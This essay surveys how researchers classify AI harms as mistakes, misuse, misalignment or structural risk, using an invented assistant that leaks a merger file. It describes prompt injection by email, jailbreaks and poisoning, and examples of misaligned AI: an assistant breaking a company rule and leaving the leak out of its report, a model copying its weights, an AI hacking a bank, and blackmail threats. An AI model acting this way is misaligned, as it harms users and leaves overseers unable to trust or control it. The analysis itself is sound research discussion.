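# How malicious actors can exploit AI errors and defects, and how misuse differs from misalignment

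## Mistakes, misuse, misalignment and attacks on AI systems

General-purpose AI systems are programs that learn from large amounts of data to do many kinds of task, such as answering questions, writing software or summarising documents. Chatbots are a familiar example. AI agents not only produce text but also take actions, such as running code or sending messages, often with little human supervision.

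AI systems sometimes invent facts, write code with security holes and follow instructions they should have ignored. Many of these failures hurt people by accident. Criminals can exploit such failures or cause them, and they can also do plenty of harm with a system that works properly. Researchers worry too about systems that act against their developers' wishes without anyone telling them to. The damage may look the same in all these cases, and writers on AI risk do not always use the same terms for them.

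### How researchers sort the risks

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the science with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use means using an AI system to harm someone on purpose, as in fraud or a cyberattack. A malfunction is a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society and the economy. The report's examples are effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

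Their chapter on malfunctions covers two topics, reliability and loss of control. Reliability is how consistently an AI system works as its developer or user intends. The best-known reliability problem is hallucination, in which a model presents false or invented content as fact. Documented cases include legal briefs that cite non-existent precedents and answers that cite a non-existent policy on reduced fares for bereaved passengers. In one medical study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the questions. Agents add further problems, such as when one exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool.

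Failures often result from a defect, a lasting weakness that makes the system fail under some conditions. The defect exists even if nobody exploits it, and a system can have one for a long time before those conditions occur. Security specialists also call a defect a vulnerability if a malicious person could exploit it to cause harm.

Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers, covers much of the same ground with four terms. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define them roughly as follows:

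- Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes by using an AI system, against the developer's wishes. A hacker might get a model's help in attacking a country's infrastructure.
- Misalignment is an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intent and causing harm. A system might give confident answers that satisfy the people checking them, although it knows the answers are wrong.
- A mistake is harm that an AI system causes without knowing that its output would lead to it. An agent that runs a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it did not know that the line needed maintenance.
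- Structural risk is harm arising from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault. Society might hand over political and economic decisions to AI bit by bit, without anyone having chosen the result.

Misuse corresponds closely to malicious use in the international report, and structural risks to systemic risks. The main difference is that Google DeepMind divides malfunctions into mistakes and misalignment, based on what the system knew.

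Shah and colleagues do not claim that every risk fits exactly one of the four areas. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the developer's computers, which would be both misuse and misalignment. A case where a company builds an AI system to defraud people seems to fit none of the areas, since the developer wanted the harm.

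### What it means for a system to "know"

The line between a mistake and misalignment depends on the word "know", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. Their test is whether the harm came about for an "intrinsic reason" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training process. The system does not have to be conscious, have a plan or be able to explain itself. A factor that a language model cannot put into words still counts if researchers could train a probe (a small program that reads the model's internal activity) to predict it.

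An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. For example, a chatbot makes a mistake if it tells a joke about death that would normally be funny to a user who is at a funeral but hasn't said so. Nothing inside the system could have revealed the problem.

This makes misalignment a much broader category than the word suggests. It includes loan software that rejects applicants from a minority group because some part of the model responds to their status. It also includes sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In one experiment, a model's verdict on an argument matched the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. Neither case involves a hidden scheme, but the category extends to what Shah and colleagues call deceptive alignment, where a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows people do not want and deliberately takes power away from them to reach it.

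A hallucination that causes harm is a mistake if the model had no information that would have shown the answer to be false, and misalignment if the model's internal activity marks the answer as false but it gives the answer anyway. The text can be the same in both cases, so a user cannot tell them apart by reading it.

Misalignment usually begins in training. The developer may reward the wrong thing, so the system learns to collect the reward without doing the job. Or the system may learn a goal that fits all its training examples but is not the intended one. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

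The two groups define misalignment differently. Bengio and colleagues define it as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users, a community or society as a whole. Under this definition, a shopping assistant designed by its maker to steer customers towards expensive goods is misaligned with the customer. It is not misaligned under Google DeepMind's definition, which is narrower but has the advantage of specifying whose intent counts.

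### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment is a property of how a system behaves, while loss of control is a possible outcome in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. People often confuse the two, partly because Shah and colleagues count one form of loss of control as misalignment.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for that outcome. The system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity. Misalignment can supply the propensity but not the other two conditions, so most misalignment does not lead to that outcome. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot threatened to blackmail and expose a user. It was misaligned, because nobody had intended it to produce such messages, but its developer could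 still control it.

Loss of control can also happen without misalignment. Someone could instruct a capable system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI systems should be free of it. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, add that people might deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and point to existing projects in which agents earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. Bengio and colleagues describe a slower route, passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. This could happen even if every system did what its developer wanted.

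### One leaked file, four causes

An invented example shows how the terms apply. A company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads their email, finds documents and sends messages for them. A confidential file about a planned merger is then sent from the account of Maria, a finance employee, to someone who should not have it.

In one example of a mistake, Maria asks an AI assistant to send a file to Daniel. She knows two Daniels, a colleague and a banker on the other side of a deal, and the assistant has no information that shows which one she means. It misreads the request and picks the banker.

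**Misuse.** Maria, who is about to leave for a competitor, asks the assistant to send the file to her private address, and it does. She is a malicious user, someone who uses an AI system to do harm.

**Outside attack.** A stranger sends Maria an email containing an instruction to find the merger papers and forward them outside the company. When Maria asks her AI assistant to summarise her new mail, it reads the instruction and carries it out. This is called prompt injection, where an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads, as if its user had given them. The stranger is an outside attacker, someone who does not operate the AI system but exploits or causes its failures, usually harming its legitimate user.

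**Misalignment.** During training, the developer rewarded the assistant for closing requests quickly, and it learned to close them by whatever means worked. A question from Daniel, the banker, is holding up one of Maria's tasks, so the assistant sends him the whole file to end the exchange. It does this even though it can see the company's rule against it, and its report to Maria doesn't mention that it sent the file.

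The misalignment version resembles a scenario from Shah and colleagues, in which a developer wants a coding system to write good code, but the system learns to get its changes accepted instead.

In all four versions, the company finds a message from Maria's account with the merger file attached. A small change in the facts can also change how the case is classified. Suppose Maria's recent mail made it obvious which Daniel she meant, but the assistant chose the banker because training had left it with a habit of picking whoever wrote last. The cause of the leak is now inside the system. In the broad sense of "know", this is misalignment, although most people would still call it a blunder.

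### Where the outside attacker belongs

The leak that the stranger caused is hard to classify. Google DeepMind's definition of misuse requires a user who intends harm, and Maria only wanted a summary of her mail. Shah and colleagues call their definition similar to one from 2018, though the earlier one also covers people who compromise an AI system to attack someone else, which would include the stranger. Calling the leak a mistake leaves out the person who planned it. Misalignment doesn't fit well either, because the assistant had no aim of its own and mistook the stranger's instruction for Maria's. One could stretch the term to cover the assistant's tendency to obey whatever it reads, since that tendency is inside the system and no designer would endorse it, but that description would also leave out the attacker.

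Researchers differ on how to classify attacks on AI systems. Bengio and colleagues cover them in a box within their discussion of reliability, which otherwise deals with unintended failures, and refer the reader to the part on cyberattacks for more. This splits the topic between malfunctions and malicious use. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, instead groups attacks on AI systems with harmful misuse and puts unintentional failures under reliability.

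*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents back to the people who run them, classifies harm by what the operator intended. It therefore puts prompt injection under "unintentional harm", along with a badly configured agent that floods another company's service with millions of queries an hour. This is reasonable for a study of operators, because the operator meant no harm, but it is a strange way to describe a deliberate attack by someone else.

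Even the word "misuse" has no single agreed meaning. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) applies it both to a person who relies in good faith on a model's wrong medical advice and to an attacker who forces a model to write malicious code. Only the attacker's case is misuse under Google DeepMind's definition, and only if the attacker is the one using the system.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks partly by what the attacker controls. Its scheme distinguishes the attacker from the user, which is necessary for describing the email case. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's primary user and types the harmful input. In indirect prompt injection, a third party controls documents or web pages that the system will read, and may use them to extract the user's own information, as happened to Maria. Attackers can also use poisoning, which means planting material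 in a system's training data, document store or memory so that it later misbehaves.

### Two questions to ask of any case

Authors use these labels differently, so it helps to ask who intended the harm in any given incident, and whether the harm depended on the system failing or working as designed.

| Why the file leaked | Who intended the harm? | Did it depend on the system failing? |
|---|---|---|
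| Mistake | Nobody | Yes: it chose the wrong recipient |
| Misuse | Maria, the user | No: it did what its user asked |
| Outside attack | The stranger | Yes: it took a stranger's text for its user's instruction |
| Misalignment | No person, though the system acted knowingly | Yes: it was competent, but at something its developer did not want |

Misuse sometimes depends on an AI system failing, though it can also rely on the system working as intended. Many developers use refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Suppose the assistant would normally refuse to send confidential files to private addresses, but Maria gets around this by wording her request cleverly. Her theft then depends on the assistant's failure to refuse. NIST calls an attacker's attempt to get past such restrictions "misuse enablement", and a prompt that does it a jailbreak.

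If "working as designed" means working as the developer intended, the assistant failed when it obeyed the stranger. Its makers built it to follow written instructions, so someone could say it did work as designed, but they meant it to follow Maria's instructions. The defect behind the failure existed before the stranger wrote anything, and an honest colleague could also have triggered it. He might forward a note, meant for a human reader, that says "please send the merger papers to everyone on this list", and the assistant might send them. That would be the same failure, even though nobody intended any harm.

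## The view that misuse and misalignment are separate problems

An AI assistant can make the same error whether or not anyone means harm. Many researchers still sort AI risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, mainly because the remedies differ. Suppose Maria's assistant sends her company's merger file to someone who shouldn't have it. If Maria is stealing the file, the company can limit which files she can open. If the assistant is misaligned, restricting Maria won't help much, because the assistant will cut the same corners for her colleagues. If it only confused two people called Daniel, having it ask Maria which one she meant would probably be enough.

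### Sorting risks by who the adversary is

Shah and colleagues created their four areas to group harms that similar safeguards could prevent. They therefore sorted harms by features such as which actor has bad intent, rather than by subjects such as "cyberattacks" and "loss of control". A cyberattack might come from a criminal using an AI system or from a misaligned system acting on its own, and a developer would have to prepare for the two differently.

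In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system. Mistakes involve no adversary and happen because the world is complicated and the system lacks some ability or information. The distinction is important because only an adversary looks for a way around each new defence.

Shah and colleagues propose different defences against misuse and misalignment. Against misuse, they first test whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. If it couldn't, they see no need for special safeguards. If it could, they try to keep bad actors from reaching that capability. Against misalignment, they try to train a system that pursues the intended goals, then add protection in case the training fails. Keeping bad actors out would not fix a system that had itself learned the wrong goal.

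Defences against misuse and misalignment are also tested differently. For misuse, testers act as malicious users and try to get harmful help from the model. For misalignment, they prompt or retrain the model to try to cause harm itself, with a harmless stand-in for the real damage, and check whether the protections around the model stop it.

Shah and colleagues also argue that developers can assess misalignment by examining the model alone, at least for particular inputs, because its causes lie in the model and its training. For misuse and mistakes, developers must also examine how people use the system. Suppose a system designs a new chemical compound that turns out to be destructive in a way the system could not have predicted. An overseer who knew everything the system knew would still have approved the design. Better oversight of the model would not have prevented this harm, although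 it might have exposed a system hiding a danger it knew about.

Another reason to keep the areas separate is that progress in AI can reduce one risk while increasing the other. Shah and colleagues expect more capable systems to make fewer mistakes, but the same improvement can make a system more useful to a criminal. A developer who treated both as a single risk could miss the increase.

Some risks fall into two areas at once, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help copy its weights. Shah and colleagues would begin with safeguards from both areas, and they leave open for future work whether such combinations need safeguards of their own. The scheme is best read as a list of adversaries to prepare for, and a single incident may involve more than one.

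Calling the AI an adversary suits a system that hides its goals and works to escape oversight. The term fits poorly with Shah and colleagues' example of biased loan software, which isn't trying to evade anything and whose bias an ordinary check of its decisions could reveal. Their definition of misalignment depends on what the system knew, but their argument for treating it separately depends on the system working against its overseers. Many cases fit the definition even though the system isn't working against its overseers.

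### Safety and security as different disciplines

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power often distinguish safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns deliberate attacks. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* applies this distinction to AI. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or operating conditions. It defines AI security as a system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

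The paper explains the difference with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message over a line where noise can garble it. To catch errors, she adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives and compares the result with her checksum. A 32-bit checksum misses only about one in four billion randomly scrambled messages.

A checksum offers no protection against Eve, who wants to change the message on purpose. Anyone can calculate a checksum from the message alone, so Eve can alter the text, calculate the new checksum and send both. Alice needs a message authentication code instead, which Eve cannot calculate without a secret key that only Alice and Bob have. A longer checksum would catch more accidental errors but would not stop Eve.

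A system can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. A driverless car may be safe in normal traffic but vulnerable to hackers. A medical system may resist data theft but give worse care to some patients because its design is biased.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* makes a similar distinction for reasons that come from auditing. It splits a risk in two when assessing it would take two different methods, and merges risks that auditors would always test together. It separates deliberate attacks from unintended failures because threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how) is a different discipline from quality assurance (checking that the system performs as expected). *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, adopts the same definitions of safety and security and also groups its topics by the defences they share. For example,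 it groups security with privacy because both rely on access rules, encryption and monitoring.

Google DeepMind draws this line slightly differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* puts misaligned goals under safety because no malicious person is involved, while Shah and colleagues treat the misaligned system as the adversary and borrow much of their second line of defence from computer security. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) takes the same approach as Shah and colleagues. It compares misaligned models with employees who betray their organisation, because both may pursue a goal that the organisation did not intend. It discusses behaviours including sabotage and attempts by a model to copy its own weights elsewhere.

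The disagreement could affect how a company divides the work. If its security staff deal only with human attackers, misalignment goes to colleagues who usually assume that nothing is trying to defeat their methods. That would be reasonable for the biased loan software but risky for a system that conceals what it is doing.

*Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that researchers have traditionally studied misuse and misalignment separately and built separate defences against them, although the paper's own method defends against both.

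### Misuse as amplified capability

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw the same distinction by asking what has to go wrong. In misuse, the harmful goal comes from the user, and the AI system helps to carry it out without having to depart from the user's wishes. In misalignment, the system's behaviour departs from the goals or limits that people intended.

They describe misuse with a formula, which in words is:

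*effective capability = f (user's own capability, AI capability, external access)*

Effective capability is what the user can do with the system's help. External access means the outside resources, such as tools and information, available while the user and the system work together. The letter *f* stands for the way the three combine. Sienicki and Sienicki call the formula schematic and say that they have not calibrated it. It can't be used to make numerical predictions, because *f* has no specified form and the quantities have no agreed units.

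The formula is still useful as a list of things to ask about a case. An expert may gain little from a system that would help a beginner a great deal. The result also depends on the task, the model's reliability and any restrictions on its use. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that a user who follows bad advice could end up worse off than without the system.

Researchers can measure how much an AI system helps people with a task by comparing people who use it with similar people who use ordinary tools and sources. The difference between the groups' results is the system's "uplift". It applies only to the task measured, so people who answer more questions correctly about a dangerous experiment may still be unable to carry it out in a laboratory.

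Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that following instructions correctly cannot prevent harm when the instructions are harmful. This is probably the strongest argument for treating the problems separately, because improving one can worsen the other. An assistant that always did exactly what its user meant would never be misaligned with Maria, but it would also be an ideal tool for her theft.

The argument is less clear-cut if alignment means following the developer's intent, as Google DeepMind defines it. A developer who wants the assistant to refuse thieves would see its help to Maria as a failure too. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that misuse and misalignment can occur together, but maintain that they are different mechanisms.

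Their model describes malicious users but has no obvious place for outside attackers. The stranger who emailed Maria gained because someone else's AI system failed, without needing AI to increase his own abilities.

### Recording who caused the harm and whether they meant it

A single word such as "misuse" combines two facts, that a person caused the harm and that the person intended it. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, record these separately. They collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications and coded each one for three causal factors, where the source gave enough detail:

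- Entity is whether a human or an AI system caused the risk by a decision or action.
- Intent is whether the harm was an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- Timing is whether the risk arises before or after deployment.

Each factor also has an "other" option, and every risk gets exactly one value per factor. A second system sorts the same risks by subject, such as privacy or misinformation. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues explain in an earlier version, *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), that they built two systems because existing lists mixed broad causes with specific hazards, which did not fit into one scheme. A reader can combine the two systems to find, for instance, both deliberate and accidental forms of discrimination.

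Slattery and colleagues were able to code 1,480 of the risks by cause. They attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans, and classed 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. These percentages are shares of the risks that writers on AI risk have chosen to list, so they don't measure how often each kind of harm happens.

Entity and intent together reproduce much of Google DeepMind's division. Misuse is human and intentional, misalignment is usually AI and intentional, and a mistake is AI and unintentional. The coding also leaves room for cases that the familiar labels pass over, such as a human who causes harm by accident while building a system. The four leaks of the merger file come out like this under the different schemes:

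| Why the file leaked | Adversary, following Shah and colleagues | Safety or security, following *AI Safety vs. AI Security* | Entity and intent, following Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | None | Safety | AI, unintentional |
| Misuse | Maria, the user | Security | Human, intentional |
| Outside attack | The stranger, who is not the user | Security | Human or other, intentional |
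| Misalignment | The assistant | Safety | AI, intentional |

All three schemes separate misuse from misalignment. The outside attack is harder to place because a person planned it and an AI system carried it out by error, but the coding allows only one entity. A coder could choose "human", which leaves out the system's error, or "other", which covers harm from humans and AI interacting. The "other" group makes up 21% of the coded risks, but it also includes risks whose cause was unclear or unstated, so that figure doesn't measure how common such interactions are.

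Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning a risk to either humans or AI simplifies cases where both contribute. They also have not tested whether people outside their team would code new risks the same way.

### When someone looks for the mistakes

Shah and colleagues leave AI mistakes out of most of their plan. They argue that when there is no adversary, standard safety engineering such as testing can greatly reduce the risk, as it does for human mistakes. This is the weakest part of the case for sorting risks by intent, because the argument no longer holds once someone starts looking for mistakes to exploit.

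Ordinary testing estimates how often a system fails in normal use. Suppose an assistant sends a file to the wrong person once in every 100,000 requests. A company that makes 1,000 requests a day would have a leak about every 100 days, and might decide to accept that. But suppose the error always follows one odd phrase in an email. An attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in every message, and the assistant will then fail nearly every time. The system hasn't changed, but the old failure rate is no longer a useful estimate of the danger. The checksum failed against Eve for the same reason.

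*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* gives a worked example of how large the gap can be, using published results from a test of whether an early version of GPT-4 would reveal email addresses it had been given earlier. The model disclosed them in 0% of trials when it had no examples of such disclosures to imitate, 51% after one example, and 84% after three. An auditor who had run only the first test would have found no problem. The model is too old for these rates to describe current systems.

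Google DeepMind's definition of a mistake does not rule out an attacker. It requires that the system did not know it was causing harm and that the user neither asked for the harm nor intended it. Both conditions can be met when a third person has deliberately caused the error. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an AI system failed to recognise sarcasm and suggested adding glue to pizza so that the cheese would stick. Someone who noticed that the system repeated jokes as advice could write "jokes" for it to repeat. The result would still count as a mistake, despite the attacker, because the user would be innocent and the system would not know better.

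Shah and colleagues limit their claim to severe harm, meaning harm on a scale that significantly affects humanity. They say that existing practices have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and admit that this is partly because the bar for severe harm is so high. That is a fair reason for a plan about catastrophes to concentrate on other risks, but it doesn't justify a company treating leaks or fraud as accidents. Even for catastrophes, they argue partly that a few non-adversarial actions could rarely cause one, which leaves open whether a few well-chosen hostile actions could.

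Some of the measures they suggest for mistakes also become weaker. One is to deploy a system in settings with progressively higher stakes and fix problems as they appear. An attacker who finds a flaw early can keep quiet about it until the stakes are higher. Keeping AI out of the most dangerous settings remains a good protection, because it limits the damage whatever the cause.

People who defend the division can reasonably reply that once someone is exploiting an error, the case has an adversary and belongs to security. Shah and colleagues say that where developers expect adversaries, they aim for protections that withstand deliberate attack, and that these should also be enough to prevent harm from mistakes. Alice's authentication code supports this claim, since it detects random noise as well as Eve's changes. For mixed cases, Shah and colleagues already recommend combining safeguards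 from each area involved.

The reply works for the email to Maria, although safeguards against misuse help little. Checking who Maria is or what she asked for would reveal nothing wrong, because she is a legitimate user with an innocent request. Safeguards designed for a misaligned system are more useful here. A limit on which files the assistant can send outside the company applies whether the assistant has learned a bad goal or is obeying a stranger. So the defenders can handle the case with the tools they have, but they would have chosen the wrong tools if they had classified it by the user's intent.

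Protecting a model against attackers doesn't always reduce accidents, however. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* points out that intensive training against hostile inputs can make a model less accurate on ordinary ones, and that fixing one weakness may create another. It therefore calls for safety and security staff to manage risks together, even though it regards their disciplines as distinct.

The reply also assumes that defenders expect an attacker before one appears. A company that sees its assistant's errors as accidents may test it only on the kind of mail its staff normally receive, which is not written to make the assistant fail.

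## The view that the division hides shared causes and responsibility

Older writing on AI risk often uses just two categories, misuse and accident. An accident here means any harm from an AI system behaving in a way nobody intended, so it includes both mistakes and misalignment. Critics argue that sorting harms by who intended them draws attention away from people who made the harm likely without wanting it, such as a manager who rushed a system to market or a customer who ignored its side effects. Some of their objections also apply to Google DeepMind's newer scheme with four areas.

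### Causes before the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both labels concern the last step before a harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system behaves in an unintended way. People then look for remedies at that step, such as punishing the culprit or asking engineers to be more careful. Often the chain of causes is much longer, with earlier chances to prevent the harm.

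They give the example of a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better vision software would not have removed that pressure.

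Zwetsloot and Dafoe call their approach a structural perspective because it examines the incentives and surroundings that shape people's decisions. They compare it to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche rather than what set the snow moving. If the slope is steep enough, removing one trigger won't help much, because another will come along.

A technology can also change incentives. Some historians think that Europe's railways contributed to the First World War, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Others dispute this, but the railways could have had that effect while working as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a similar danger from AI. Better analysis of surveillance data might let one country find another's hidden missiles and submarines. The second country might then escalate during a crisis for fear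 of losing its weapons, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

The argument also applies to the assistant that leaked Maria's merger file. Suppose its supplier left out a confirmation step before messages leave the company, because rival assistants were faster without one. Without that step, the assistant can more easily send the file to the wrong Daniel, follow instructions in a stranger's email, or send a file just to close a request. An investigator who sorts these leaks by intent would put them in three different groups and might never notice that the supplier's decision contributed to all of them. However, a confirmation step would not stop Maria from stealing the file, because she would confirm the message herself.

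A commenter called zeshen defended the labels "accident" and "misuse" in reply to Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. Zeshen compared AI with guns, arguing that better safety rules can stop someone from mistaking a real gun for a prop, while school shootings call for different laws and better security. Both problems have complicated causes, zeshen said, but the labels still help people choose a remedy. Krueger answered that AI is too unlike guns for the comparison to work, though the labels might be useful in some very limited contexts.

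Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to keep the two older categories and add to them. Google DeepMind's scheme includes structural risk as a separate area, but only for harms with no single party at fault. This covers the railways but not the Uber crash, in which particular engineers turned off a brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to look for structural causes behind every harm, including apparent accidents and misuse. Treating structural risk as a separate area can wrongly suggest that harms in the other three areas have no structural causes.

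### Whether the word "accident" excuses negligence

David Krueger, an AI researcher, objects to the labels "accident" and "misuse" mainly because of what they imply about responsibility for existential risk (x-risk), meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, since they would get the benefits while other people bore much of the risk. Calling a resulting disaster an accident would make it sound unpredictable and excuse developers who should have known better. But "misuse" would suggest that someone had set out to destroy the world, which hardly anyone wants to do. Krueger thinks people are more likely to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

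Several commenters replied that an accident can be somebody's fault. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's paper on the four areas, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that "accident" makes it sound as if the solution is for developers to be more careful, when incentives will push them to be less careful.

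Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, understood "accident" as Krueger did, and pointed out that road safety specialists are moving away from the word because it suggests that nobody is to blame for a crash. Steven Byrnes replied that the official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had the word in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. The commenters were partly arguing about how listeners understand the word, and they relied only on examples and personal impressions.

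Byrnes also proposed a question that avoids the word: if an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks, kills everyone, did the people who turned it on want that to happen? Byrnes found the question useful because newcomers tend to assume the answer must be yes, even after hearing many times that the worry is about an AGI killing everyone when nobody wanted it to.

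Rob Bensinger restated the test as whether the developers intended the bad outcome, and applied it to harms short of extinction, such as a global dictatorship. Some cases seem to be both misuse and accident, such as when someone uses an AI system to try to become a dictator but cannot control the system. Bensinger would count these as accidents, because a person's wishes make little difference if the system does not carry them out.

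The two versions of the test give different results when the developer and the user are different people. Maria wanted to steal the merger file, but the assistant's developer did not want her to. This is misuse under Byrnes's question if Maria counts as the person who turned the system on, but an accident under Bensinger's wording. Both commenters were thinking mainly of developers who run their own systems, so the test needs adjusting for ordinary commercial products.

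Krueger replied to Byrnes that "a known side-effect is not an accident." Both versions of the test depend on what people wanted, not on what they knew. They give the same result for a developer who expected a one-in-ten chance of disaster and went ahead as for one who had no way of knowing the risk. Google DeepMind's definitions have a similar gap, because they separate mistakes from misalignment by what the AI system knew and leave out what its developer knew. Slattery and colleagues come closer to accounting for the developer's knowledge in their database of AI risks. They treat expected harm as intentional, which would arguably include a side effect that the developer foresaw.

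Another commenter, Evan Murphy, suggested "gross negligence" or "recklessness" as a better name for the risk. Bensinger thought this would backfire, because researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was meant for someone else. He also thought it would shift discussion from the properties of the AI system to the developers' psychology.

Byrnes eventually agreed that dividing AGI risks into misuse and accident works poorly. For example, if two countries each used AI systems to try to win a war and humanity died in the crossfire, the systems might have done what their generals asked, and neither side need have been malicious. Byrnes still wanted to separate systems that do what their designers intend from those that do things their designers never wanted. Krueger doubted even this distinction, since neither country's designers would have intended to wipe out humanity.

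Krueger's objection is convincing when people use the two labels to decide who is responsible, but less so when engineers use them to work out what went wrong inside a system, because a developer's negligence doesn't change which part failed. An investigator can ask Byrnes's question first, then ask who knew about the risk and could have reduced it.

### When the owner gets what he wants

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) starts from three common definitions. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI system wanted it but its human creators did not. In an accident, the people in power did not want it, but it happened through error. Grace then describes a case in which someone knowingly accepts a terrible side effect.

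Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. The decision will determine whether his company thrives or struggles, which will change his life. He suspects that if other companies keep buying such systems, they will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as companies buy petrol vehicles even when the people involved believe climate change will be catastrophic.

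The systems' only goal turns out to be for certain businesses to succeed in name. Over time they gather money and influence, and they eventually devote all the resources in the universe to many thriving 21st-century businesses, a future Grace regards as worthless.

All three labels seem to fit. The outcome looks like misalignment because it satisfies the AI systems' strange values. It also looks like misuse because people like Bob knowingly preferred it to a long human future in which their businesses did less well. And it may have been an accident by the technology's makers or by legislators, who left the decision to Bob.

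Grace concludes that it makes little sense to trace the outcome to one party's values. The AI system offered Bob a bargain that gave him a great business, gave the system the future, and left everyone else worse off. The bargain depended as much on Bob's indifference to distant people as on the system's aims. Grace thinks an ordinary economy could easily produce this result, because people often buy things that harm others.

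Defenders of the division can still classify the case. Bob did not want the bad future, so by Byrnes's test the case was not misuse. Under Google DeepMind's definitions, it would probably count as misalignment if the systems knew they were acting against their developers' intent. It would probably also count as a structural risk, because the outcome required many buyers. Bensinger's reason for calling mixed cases accidents fits less well, since Bob got the business he wanted.

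This answer is right that engineers should fix the systems' aims, but it barely addresses Bob. If a safer system earned him less, he might not buy it, and its maker might stop selling it. Grace's story is a thought experiment, so it cannot show how likely this outcome is. But people already face smaller versions of Bob's choice, as when a shop owner keeps a misleading sales chatbot because it brings in more money.

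### Whom people blame when an AI system hacks a bank

The LessWrong commenters disagreed about whether people blame someone who did not intend a harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) provides some evidence from five online experiments with adults in the UK and the US. Carro and Lagnado recruited 50 people for the first experiment and about 160 for each of the others.

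Participants read a short story in which an AI system talks with a user called Henry Brown and then hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank, costing the bank and its customers millions of dollars. They rated from 0 to 100 how much Brown and the AI system each caused the loss, how much each was to blame and how well each could have foreseen it. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each one's contribution.

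In the second experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided 159 people into three groups of just over 50. One group read that Brown told the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank, which is a case of misuse. Another read that he only asked it to "generate money quickly" and that the AI chose hacking on its own. The third group read that Brown only mentioned needing money for a political campaign, and that the AI decided wealth would increase its own influence and hacked the bank to get it.

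The fourth experiment added the AI's developer to the first two stories. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer had learned from its own tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chose the method, the developer had failed to run proper security tests. The first version had 81 participants and the second had 78. The table gives the mean ratings, rounded to whole numbers.

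| Story | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Cause: developer | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Blame: developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose hacking | 82 | 62 | – | 87 | 47 | – |
| AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | – | 50 | 74 | – |
| AI chose the goal and hacking | 48 | 78 | – | 49 | 73 | – |
| User chose hacking, developer added | 86 | 54 | 78 | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chose hacking, developer added | 38 | 73 | 82 | 36 | 68 | 82 |

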